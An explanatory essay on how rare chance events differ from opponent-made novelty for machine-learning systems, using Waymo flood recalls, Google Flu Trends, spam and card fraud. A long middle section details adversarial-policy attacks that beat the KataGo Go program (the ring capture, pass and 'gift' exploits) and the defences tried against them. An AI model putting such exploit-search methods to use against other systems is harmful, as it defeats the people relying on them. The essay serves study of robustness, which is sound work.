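# Natural long tails and adversarially generated novelty

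## How do rare events that arise by chance differ from novelty made by an opponent?

Machine-learning systems tend to fail on cases unlike the ones they learned from. Some of these cases arise by chance, and others are made by an opponent. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which Waymo reported a defect to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes an example of the first kind. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and continued at a lower speed. Severe weather had hit San Antonio, and the road was impassable, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

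Other unfamiliar cases exist because someone searched for inputs that a system gets wrong. For example, a scammer might send a message to a test account, see it land in the spam folder, and keep changing a few words until a version reaches the inbox. The car and the filter both err on something unfamiliar, but the flood would have happened whatever software the car ran. The scammer settled on that wording only because that particular filter lets it pass.

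The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with a lot of data. A situation can fall short of this because the world is large and untidy, or because someone is working against the model. The difference between these two causes bears on how far people can rely on complex models in such situations.

### Learned models and the cases they meet

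A learned model is a program that developers build from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect the examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. For a spam filter, the examples are old messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. Developers don't give it a definition of a scam. The filter learns whatever patterns happened to separate the two groups of messages and applies those patterns to new mail.

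A model's input distribution is how often it receives each kind of case in use. A self-driving car, for example, encounters many dry roads, fewer wet ones, and very few under a foot of water. Training relies on the assumption that the cases in use will resemble the training data. Distribution shift is any change between the two, such as when a car trained in a desert city operates in snow.

A model can also fail without any shift. If one trip in 50,000 runs into flood water, and the same was true when the developers were collecting data, the model may fail because the data held too few floods to learn from. Floods are part of the natural long tail, which is the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together common, and that arise without regard to the model's weaknesses. For example, a thousand kinds of rare situation, each occurring once in a million trips, add up to one trip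 in every thousand.

Waymo's 2026 incidents are a fair sample of rare events that arise by chance. The April flood led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes another recall, after cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into the zones. The recall reported by Chen (2026) in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* came in November. That same month, water spouted from manhole covers on Oak Street in San Francisco, and a Waymo stopped in front of it, blocking one of the few lanes still usable, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. Nobody arranged either flood to make the software fail, but the two required different responses. The car should have stopped in April but kept going, and on Oak Street it stopped when it should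 have found a way round.

Adversarial novelty, by contrast, consists of new cases that arise because someone or something searched for inputs the model gets wrong. An opponent here is any person, group or system that gains from the model's errors and changes its own behavior accordingly.

### Wiener's two devils, and two computers

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew this distinction before spam existed. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he pictured the scientist as playing a game against disorganisation, and thought it important to know which sort of devil disorganisation is.

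Wiener's Augustinian devil is named after St Augustine, who held that evil is an absence with no power of its own. This devil is only the measure of our own weakness. Uncovering it may take everything we have, but it then stays uncovered, because it will not change its policy just to confuse us further. The Manichaean devil comes from a religion in which evil is a force at war with good. He is trying to win, so he keeps his policy secret, bluffs, and changes the policy when we show signs of working it out. Wiener compared nature to the Augustinian devil, quoting Einstein: "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean."

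Wiener concluded from the difference between the two devils that a research physicist can take his time, because nature does not change in response to his methods. One good idea can make up for many failures, so his work depends on his best moments. A chess player's results depend on his worst moments, since an alert opponent is ready to exploit any mistake. Wiener admitted that he might be prejudiced, having done effective science while his chess suffered from carelessness at critical moments. He also thought that expecting an honourable enemy helps scientists in the laboratory but makes them easy to dupe in war and politics.

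In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham drew a similar contrast for engineers. Most engineering deals with what they called Murphy's computer, after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. Parts fail and programs have bugs, sometimes at awkward moments, but nobody chooses when. Satan's computer is a network controlled by an adversary, and it may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

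Anderson and Needham drew their evidence from cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges machines use to establish who they are talking to. Although a protocol may be only two to five messages long, a flaw in one that Denning and Sacco published in 1982 went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in one that Needham designed with Michael Schroeder went unnoticed for seventeen. To exploit the flaw in Needham's protocol, an attacker accepts an honest connection from one party and passes the material on to another, posing as the first. Anderson and Needham compare this to beating a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two of them at once and relaying the moves. Years of ordinary traffic would have been unlikely to expose the flaw, because networks do not relay messages in that pattern by accident.

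### A test for telling them apart

Wiener's devils differ in whether they change policy in response to us. Let $f$ be the model and $P$ the input distribution. When novelty is natural, $P$ does not depend on $f$, so a car would meet the same floods and roadworks if it ran a different model. When novelty is adversarial, the distribution depends on the model, which we write as $P_f$, and it shifts towards inputs that $f$ gets wrong.

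We can define "towards $f$'s errors" more precisely. Let $E_f$ be the set of inputs that $f$ gets wrong, and let $g$ be another model that makes different errors. $P_f(E_f)$ is the share of cases that fall in $E_f$ while $f$ is in use, and $P_g(E_f)$ is the share that would fall in $E_f$ if $g$ were in use instead. The two are equal for natural novelty, but $P_f(E_f)$ is larger for adversarial novelty because opponents search for the errors of whichever model is in use.

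A distribution that does not depend on the model can still change over time, as when winters get wetter or cities build new junctions. Such distribution shifts, even bad ones, count as natural if they would have happened whichever model was in use.

The general idea of a distribution that depends on the model comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from putting a model with parameters $\theta$ to use, and they judge the model by its "performative risk",

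$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta),$$

which is the average loss $\ell$ over the cases $Z$ that the model itself helps to bring about. In ordinary machine learning $\theta$ appears only in the loss, so a better fit to the data means a lower risk. Here it appears twice. Adjusting the model changes its mistakes and also changes which cases arrive, and an improvement measured on last year's cases may be gone once the new cases come in.

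The framework also includes a measure of how strongly the world responds to a model. A distribution map has sensitivity $\varepsilon$ if the distance between $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ is always at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the two sets of parameters. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's" distance, which is roughly how much probability would have to be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the distribution does not depend on the model. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the loss function is well behaved, a developer who keeps retraining on the latest data will settle on a model that needs no further retraining. When those conditions fail, retraining may never settle.

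This framework leaves open two things that the test for adversarial novelty needs. The first is whether events shift towards the model's errors. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The outcome depends on the model, but it shifts towards the model's prediction, not towards its errors.

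The other is memory. In the basic framework, a model must produce the same distribution every time someone deploys it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environment therefore reacts to each model as if it were the first. But scammers facing a new filter begin from the tricks that beat the old one, so for a real opponent $P_f$ depends on the earlier models as well as the current one. The survey also covers extensions with memory, and it counts adversarial attacks on models as an instance of the general scheme.

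### From weather to fraud

A distribution can change a little or a lot in response to a model, whether or not anyone intends it, so real cases fall along a range. Four cases illustrate the range well enough.

Weather does not respond to a model's weaknesses. Waymo's first remedy after the April flood was to restrict where and when its cars ran, using weather controls and changes to their maps. When heavy rain came to the Bay Area on 18 November, the company suspended its service there, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later it announced a pause ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). These measures do change the distribution of cases that reach the cars, and the company bases them on what it knows about its model. But they reduce the number of cases the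 model is likely to get wrong, and that effect lasts because storms do not move in response to where the taxis go, whereas a fraudster who found one bank branch closed would try another.

Some people adapt without hostility. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) used game theory to analyse how pedestrians and self-driving cars interact at crosswalks. With human drivers, crossing is a mild game of chicken. The driver will probably stop, but a "tiny risk of injury or death" keeps most pedestrians careful, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*. A car programmed to be cautious removes that risk. When pedestrians are confident that the car will yield, there is "nothing to stop you from taking the right of way", as Millard-Ball said on a podcast summarised in UCLA Luskin's *Millard-Ball on Programming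 Autonomous Vehicles for Safety*. He expected more jaywalking, cyclists riding in the middle of the lane, and parents more willing to let children play in residential streets.

UC Santa Cruz announced this prediction, which came from a model of behaviour, in October 2016, when there were few driverless cars to observe. It is still a good illustration. Data from streets full of human drivers show how people behave when they are slightly afraid of cars, and cautious driverless cars would make those data out of date. However, pedestrians would move only partly towards the car's errors. They step out because they expect the car to stop, which delays its passengers, but they have every reason to avoid situations in which it would fail to detect them.

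A virus that evolves past immunity responds to errors much more directly, and without intention. Immune memory works somewhat like a learned model, in that earlier infections and vaccines are its training data and it recognises what resembles them. A virus makes random mistakes when it copies itself. Most are useless to it, but a variant that existing antibodies recognise poorly infects more people, leaves more copies and soon becomes the common form. In a population with different immunity, a different variant would have spread. This process is blind selection, which finds the gaps in a model or a defence by trial and retention. Wiener described the mechanism in general terms when he discussed Darwin. He argued that variation followed by pruning leaves a residue that looks purposeful, because "purposelessness is in its very nature transitory". A virus doesn't fit neatly into either of his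 two categories of devil. It is Augustinian in that it cannot bluff, but its policy changes when a defence against it is found, which Wiener had reserved for the Manichaean devil.

A deliberate opponent is the extreme case. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while the central computers were busy overnight. It wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine checked the number the customer typed against the strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine noticed that he could write a stranger's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and draw the stranger's money. He taught the trick to others. There were at least two criminal trials, and the bad publicity forced the bank to check every transaction online. Wear or a printing fault would practically never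 have produced a card with one person's account number and another person's PIN, but the criminal made one because the machines would accept it.

Language models have made this kind of search faster, since they can produce another version of a message in seconds. In June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime operation, alleging that its members had used Google's Gemini to help build spam messages, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026).

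### Why dependence on errors matters more than malice

Wiener's war work suggests that hostility is not what separates an opponent's novelty from rare chance events. During the Second World War he tried to build a device that would tell anti-aircraft gunners where a bomber would be when their shell arrived, up to 20 seconds after firing. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, described the device to Sina Najafi in *The Ontology of the Enemy*. Radar followed the plane, and the machine used statistics of its movements over the last several tens of seconds to predict the next ones. The calculation was the same whether the plane rocked because of the pilot's hand, a design fault or a gust of wind.

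The pilot was hostile, but he knew nothing of the device and would have swerved in the same way if the gunners had used another one. Under the $P$ versus $P_f$ test, his swerves therefore count as natural variation, like gusts of wind. The device worked badly, never predicting more than a couple of seconds ahead, because pilots are hard to predict and no two fly alike. If the gunners had used it long enough for pilots to learn which manoeuvres threw it off, the problem would have become adversarial without the pilots becoming any more hostile.

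Events can also depend on a model's predictions when nobody is trying to defeat it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest way home from a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the road jams and the prediction turns out wrong. The model has caused its own error through people who wanted it to be right. The damage stays small because nobody benefits from the error, and drivers who see the jam take another route. A virus or a scammer does benefit from a model's error, so it keeps exploiting the weakness for as long as the weakness exists.

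Suppose a filter wrongly passes one scam wording in a hundred. A scammer who picks a wording and sends it without testing it has a 1% chance of getting through. A scammer who tries up to 200 wordings and keeps the first that passes succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, if the tries are independent. If the developers make the filter ten times better, the scammer needs about 2,000 tries for the same chance. The 1% figure is correct for wordings that nobody has selected, but it is useless for predicting how often a persistent scammer will succeed. The calculation is the same whether the tries come from a patient criminal or from copying errors in a virus.

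A deliberate opponent is usually faster than one that evolves by natural selection, and harder to predict, because it can plan ahead. Selection keeps only what works now, whereas a person can practise on a private copy of the filter or save a good trick until it will be most useful. Unlike a virus, though, a card fraudster can be deterred by the threat of prison.

The test is hard to apply. To compare $P_f$ with $P_g$ properly, a company would have to run two models side by side in similar places and see whether they received different cases. Usually it has one model and a rising error rate, and must guess whether conditions have changed on their own or someone has learned to exploit the model. Inspecting individual failures may not help, since the same input can arise by chance or be made by an opponent. Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter whose designers protected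 the amount of money on each token but forgot to protect the tariff. A random fault in the tariff code might occasionally have given a household cheap power. People who knew of the gap could make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. A corrupted token and a forged one could be indistinguishable to the meter, so only the number of such tokens would reveal the forgery.

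## What does the stable-world principle claim, and where do opponents fit in it?

The stable-world principle, which Gigerenzer (2023) presents in *Psychological AI*, holds that complex algorithms do best when a situation is well defined and stable and data are plentiful. Human intelligence, in his view, evolved to cope with all other situations, whether data are plentiful or not. He introduces the principle by asking why AI can easily beat the best human chess players yet struggles with captchas, the small tests that websites use to tell people from programs, and why big data helped astronomers but failed to predict the financial crisis of 2008. He thinks more computing power and better data will solve only some of the hard problems, and he offers the principle as a way to tell which.

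### Small worlds and large worlds

The principle builds on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew a century ago. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk, because she knows every pocket the ball can land in, what each one pays and how likely each one is. In Gigerenzer's notation, she knows the set $S$ of all future states and the set $C$ of all their consequences. A small world is a situation in which someone knows both perfectly. If the wheel might be bent, she no longer knows the probabilities. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, but the world is still small because she still knows $S$ and $C$.

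In a large world, people know $S$ and $C$ only in part, or cannot know them because they change in unexpected ways. Gigerenzer reserves the word "uncertainty" for this case. He argues that nobody can put meaningful probabilities on such a world, even as personal guesses. Probabilities have to add up to 1 over a complete list of possibilities, and here there isn't one. A forecaster could add an entry for "anything else" and give it 2%, but she could not say what would follow if it happened, so it would be of little use for planning.

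The term "small world" comes from Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the standard account of rational choice in the 1950s. In that account, a person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to Gigerenzer, Savage thought the theory applied only to small worlds and that using it to plan a picnic or play chess would be "ridiculous".

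Those two examples are large for different reasons. Nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic. The rules of chess determine every possible position, but there are far too many for anyone to work through. Gigerenzer nonetheless counts chess and Go as well-defined, stable situations. Both men have a point, since a game that is small in theory can still be large for the person playing it.

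### Why a simple rule can beat a flexible model

Gigerenzer's case against complexity in large worlds is partly statistical. Bias is the error of a model too rigid to follow the real pattern, like a straight line drawn through a curve. Variance, which Gigerenzer calls estimation error, is the error of a model so flexible that it also fits random quirks in its training data. If developers fitted that model to a second sample from the same source, its predictions would change noticeably.

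Some simple rules reduce variance but increase bias. For example, a doctor could predict a patient's survival by counting the good signs and the bad signs, giving each sign equal weight. She avoids errors in estimating weights, but her rule will be biased if one sign matters far more than the others. Gigerenzer reports that equal weights did as well as two standard regression methods at predicting cancer survival when researchers built the models on one population and applied them to another. He also describes a rule for judges deciding on bail that uses only a defendant's age and number of earlier missed court dates. The rule matched machine-learning models that used all 64 features in the court data.

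However, variance shrinks as data grow, so it is a reason to avoid complex models only where data are scarce. The rest of the argument is that patterns change. Suppose that searches for winter coats rise and fall with the flu every year. Using those searches to predict flu would not be a statistical mistake, and ten more years of data would strengthen the link. But the model would fail badly the first time an outbreak came in June.

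When patterns can change, Gigerenzer recommends paying most attention to the latest evidence. He imagines a parent deciding whether a child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees. Yesterday, however, a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. One more accident hardly changes the totals, so the river still has the better long-run record. A sensible parent would ignore that record and conclude that the river has changed.

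### The case of Google Flu Trends

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google's engineers started with 50 million search queries, tested 450 million algorithms, and settled on 45 variables, which they combined in a secret formula. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on the following year.

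When swine flu struck in the spring of 2009, Google Flu Trends produced estimates that were too low for months. Its model had learned that flu is high in winter and low in summer. Google's engineers then raised the number of variables to about 160. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) explains that the new version was developed with data from the start of the pandemic. It followed the second wave better, but between August 2011 and September 2013 it overestimated doctor visits for flu in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. Google updated the model again in 2013 and 2014, and shut it down a year later.

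Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a very simple rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, this recency rule's predictions were off by an average of 9% of the true value, against 20% for Google Flu Trends. The rule was more accurate in every year and against every version of the model.

However, the recency rule used the latest official count, while Google's original model worked from search volumes. Later studies gave complex models the official counts too. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the previous three weeks of official figures and Google estimates. This cut the error of Google's estimates by 44% overall, and by 80% in the bad season of 2012–13. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza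 outbreaks using Google searches*, adding Google's data to a model that was repeatedly refitted to past flu levels reduced its errors by 16% to 53%.

Google's formula also merged all the search terms into a single variable, which left no way to adjust when people changed what they searched for, as *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) points out. The paper's ARGO model combines recent flu figures with search data, and it beat every version of Google Flu Trends. Together, these studies are better evidence for using fresh data than for using few variables. Gigerenzer accepts that a model can combine recent data with big data, but objects that such hybrids are less transparent.

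The recency rule's advantage is also limited to short-term forecasts. Gigerenzer describes a test of it against a neural network, a random forest and two regression models. None of them beat the rule when predicting one or two weeks ahead. At three to four weeks its advantage had faded, and the neural network predicted best. A later test covered February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the usual pattern of flu. Exponential smoothing, another simple method, predicted best in that test. It averages past values and gives the recent ones more weight.

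Google Flu Trends failed because of natural distribution shift. Nobody was trying to fool the model. Flu viruses evolve to evade antibodies, but a strain that spread in summer did not benefit from Google's underestimate.

### Two meanings of "unstable"

Gigerenzer's definition of a large world covers two problems. The process can change, so that familiar events happen at new times or rates. The list of possible states can also be open, so that something can happen that nobody had thought to include.

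Flu Trends' errors came mostly from a changing process. It always predicted a percentage, so the answer could never be of a new kind, but the timing of outbreaks and the way people searched changed. Repeating last week's figure works well against this sort of change because that figure already reflects most of it.

The natural long tail can be stable in one sense and unstable in the other. Suppose the process that produces rare road situations never changes, so each one always stays exactly as common as it is now. Nobody can list all of these situations, and cars keep running into ones that are missing from their data. Recent trips don't prepare a car for them, because a car that assumes the next trip will be like the last will be right almost every time but wrong when it reaches a flooded road. More data does help, because each rare situation that developers record will come up again at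 the same rate.

A process can also change without producing new kinds of outcome. A roulette wheel with a worn bearing may start to favour some numbers, but the croupier still knows every pocket the ball can land in. Advice for an "unstable" world therefore depends on the kind of instability. Discarding old data makes sense if the process has changed, but if the process is stable and has a long tail, the old data may contain the only record of a rare event such as a flood.

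### Chess, Go and captchas

Neither meaning of "unstable" refers to opponents. Gigerenzer lists chess and Go as stable because their rules are fixed and known to everyone, even though both games have an opponent who gains from every mistake. An opponent can choose any legal move but cannot bring in a new piece.

A program that tries to solve captchas also faces an opponent, the designer, who looks for puzzles that people find easy and current programs get wrong. When programs learned to read distorted letters, designers could switch to photographs of traffic lights. Programs now solve many of the text and picture puzzles that once stopped them, so Gigerenzer's example is dated, but designers can still create new kinds of puzzles.

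In both chess and captchas, the distribution of inputs depends on the model, so it is $P_f$ in the notation introduced earlier. But a chess player chooses from a closed list of moves, while a captcha designer can add new options. If chess and Go are stable, as the principle holds, then a complex model should do well in a closed world with plenty of data, even against an opponent. Researchers have tested this directly on Go.

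### How a program learns from playing itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, created by David Wu, is the strongest open-source Go program.

KataGo learns by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited version of Wu's conversation on the All Things Go podcast, explains the process. A neural network takes a board position, predicts the most plausible next moves, and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search procedure then plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and continues from there. The network and search together play better than the network alone. KataGo plays many games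 this way, and training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The current training run has produced about 95 million games since November 2020, according to KataGo's training site.

Self-play might seem like perfect preparation for an opponent, because the player trains against a copy of itself that is always equally strong and gains from every mistake the player makes. Mathematicians have proved that in idealised versions of self-play, the players converge on a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a way of playing that no opponent can exploit.

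Real self-play has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who keeps adapting to its latest opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same risk for learning programs, which can lose the ability to beat their own earlier versions. One remedy is to train against a mixture of all past versions, but this wastes many games on weak opponents.

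A copy also has the same blind spots as the original. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, its copy will too, so neither has a reason to attack the group and expose the error.

### The attacks on KataGo

To find those blind spots, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It used those outputs to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

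The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

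So they trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until the move before it loses the ring. The adversary won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. More search helped only somewhat. At ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

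The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. It wins only because it has learned to exploit one weakness in its opponent. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the trick, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

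Wu offered an explanation in a comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network passes information from each point on the board to its neighbours, so it may count a group's liberties by adding them up along the chain of stones. This works when the chain has ends. In a ring, the count can keep going round and include the same liberties more than once, so a doomed group looks safe. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the rest of the fight intact, the misjudgement disappeared. He was over 70% confident in the broad account.

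In the same comment, Wu estimated that large rings which are not already safe come up in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. Professional tournaments produce a notable one every few years, and it usually makes the Go news. For a program facing ordinary players, the ring is therefore part of the natural long tail, and mistakes on it barely affect the program's average results. Wang's adversary built such a ring in nearly every game. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

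### What happened when people tried to fix it

Wu first responded by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that already had a ring on the board. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

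Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. That program should have been safe if the weakness came only from passing messages between neighbours.

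The table gives the main results. Wang and colleagues measured the results in the first two rows, and Tseng and colleagues measured the rest. "Search" is the number of positions the defending program examined per move.

| Defending program | Attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on some rings | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
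| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Ring attack, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on the newer attacks too | Ring attack, retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | New adversary that skipped the earlier rounds | 512 | 81% |
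| Vision-transformer program | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, gets KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Developing the attack took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

These defences did help. The new adversary in the seventh row won only 4% of games once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Within the nine rounds, finding each new attack took far more computing than learning to stop it, about 18 times as much in total. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might one day protect against all of them. But KataGo learned each ring almost as a separate fact, so it would learn to beat one variant and then lose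 to the next, even though the variants look much alike to human players and are about equally easy for them to handle.

The transformer result weakens at least the part of Wu's explanation about networks that only pass messages between neighbours. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays against itself may have little reason to explore. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed transformer layers with conventional ones, and the original adversary's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. But they tested their network only against that adversary, starting from 24 known openings. Wu's first defence passed an even easier version of this test and then lost to a retrained attacker.

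KataGo now has transformer networks, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. Wu said on the All Things Go podcast that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for any set of examples to cover.

*GARIP* (2026) tests a self-play training method that keeps a program close to a running average of its past play, to stop it from cycling through the same strategies. The researchers measured weakness as Wang's team had, by freezing each trained program and training a new opponent against it. The averaging helped in games where plain self-play cycles. In a game where it doesn't, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and the new opponent won 25% of the time. Self-play therefore doesn't always produce fragile programs,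 but a program's results against its own copies don't show whether it is fragile.

### Where opponents fit

KataGo performs in ordinary games as the stable-world principle predicts. It is a complex model that learned from tens of millions of games played under fixed rules, and no human can match it in normal play. It lost to Wang's adversary under the same rules and on the same board, so the principle's conditions do not distinguish those losses from its success in ordinary games.

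Gigerenzer could reply that the adversary made the situation unstable, because KataGo suddenly met positions it had hardly ever seen. That is a fair use of the word, but it changes the principle's claim about games. Fixed rules would no longer be enough to make Go stable, and it would be stable only as long as nobody studied the program for weaknesses. It would also be hard to tell in advance whether the principle applied, since KataGo's years of excellent results gave no warning of the attack.

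A defender of the principle could also point out that Wang's team attacked a program that was not being updated. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept updating while attackers searched for its weaknesses might resist them better. Such updating is similar to Gigerenzer's advice to favour recent evidence, but each update would also give the attackers a new target.

A closed world still helps against an opponent, because the list of moves is fixed and a perfect defence therefore exists in principle. Wu says that researchers have fully solved Go on a 5 by 5 board, so a program could play there with no weaknesses. Savage's view of chess applies to the full board, which has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions. Nobody can check them all, so an adversary can look for mistakes in the positions that training never reached. In an open world, the defender doesn't have a complete list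 to check.

It is therefore better to ask separately whether a situation's list of possible states or moves is closed, and whether anyone gains from the model's errors and acts on them. Gigerenzer's principle deals mainly with the first question. A process can change over time in any of the four cells below.

| | **Indifferent:** nothing searches for the model's errors | **Opposed:** an opponent searches for the model's errors |
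|---|---|---|
| **Closed world:** the full list of states or moves is known | Roulette | Go |
| **Open world:** no full list exists | Driving through storms and roadworks | Filtering spam |

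## Can more data close a natural long tail?

When a driverless car fails in a rare situation, its developers can add that situation to the training data, and no opponent will respond by devising a harder one. If they keep doing this, the car should make fewer mistakes. How quickly that happens depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that there are too many for developers to catch.

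### Koopman's two lists

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, asked where developers would stand after a billion miles of testing. He supposed that a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. The same rate could come from 100 kinds of surprise that each occur once every 100 million miles, or from 100,000 kinds that each occur once every 100 billion miles.

A billion test miles would produce about 1,000 surprises with either list. With the short list, each kind would turn up about ten times, and the developers could, with luck, fix them all. With the long list, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises would be of different kinds, but those kinds would make up only about 1% of the list. Even if the developers fixed every one, about 99,000 kinds would remain, and the car would average 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

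More testing would eventually cover even the long list, since it is finite. After 100 billion miles, the developers would have seen about 63% of the kinds. But Waymo's cars had driven only 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them in the final three months, according to Waymo's published safety data. At that pace, 100 billion miles would take almost 500 years.

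Koopman meant the two lists as an illustration. He suspected that real roads have a heavy tail like the long list, but he marked this with a question mark on his slide.

### What a test log can reveal

Developers don't know how long their list of rare cases is, but their records contain some clues. The simplest tool is the rule of three. If a car has driven $n$ miles without a certain failure, then with 95% confidence, the failure's true rate is at most about $3/n$ per mile. This is because at a rate of $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without the failure would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$.

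A company would therefore need 300 million miles without a critical mishap to show that its car has fewer than one per 100 million miles. A single mishap along the way would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Koopman advises testing for three to ten times the target distance. By the same factor-of-three rule, a failure that had never occurred in Waymo's 271.3 million miles could still occur as often as once every 90 million miles, or about every five months at the fleet's pace in spring 2026.

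The rule of three covers one failure, chosen in advance. For everything not yet seen, statisticians use a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds of case that are not yet in the data:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The estimate works because an observation whose kind appears nowhere else in the log would have been new to someone who had only the rest of the log. The share of such observations is $N_1/n$, and the next observation should be new about as often.

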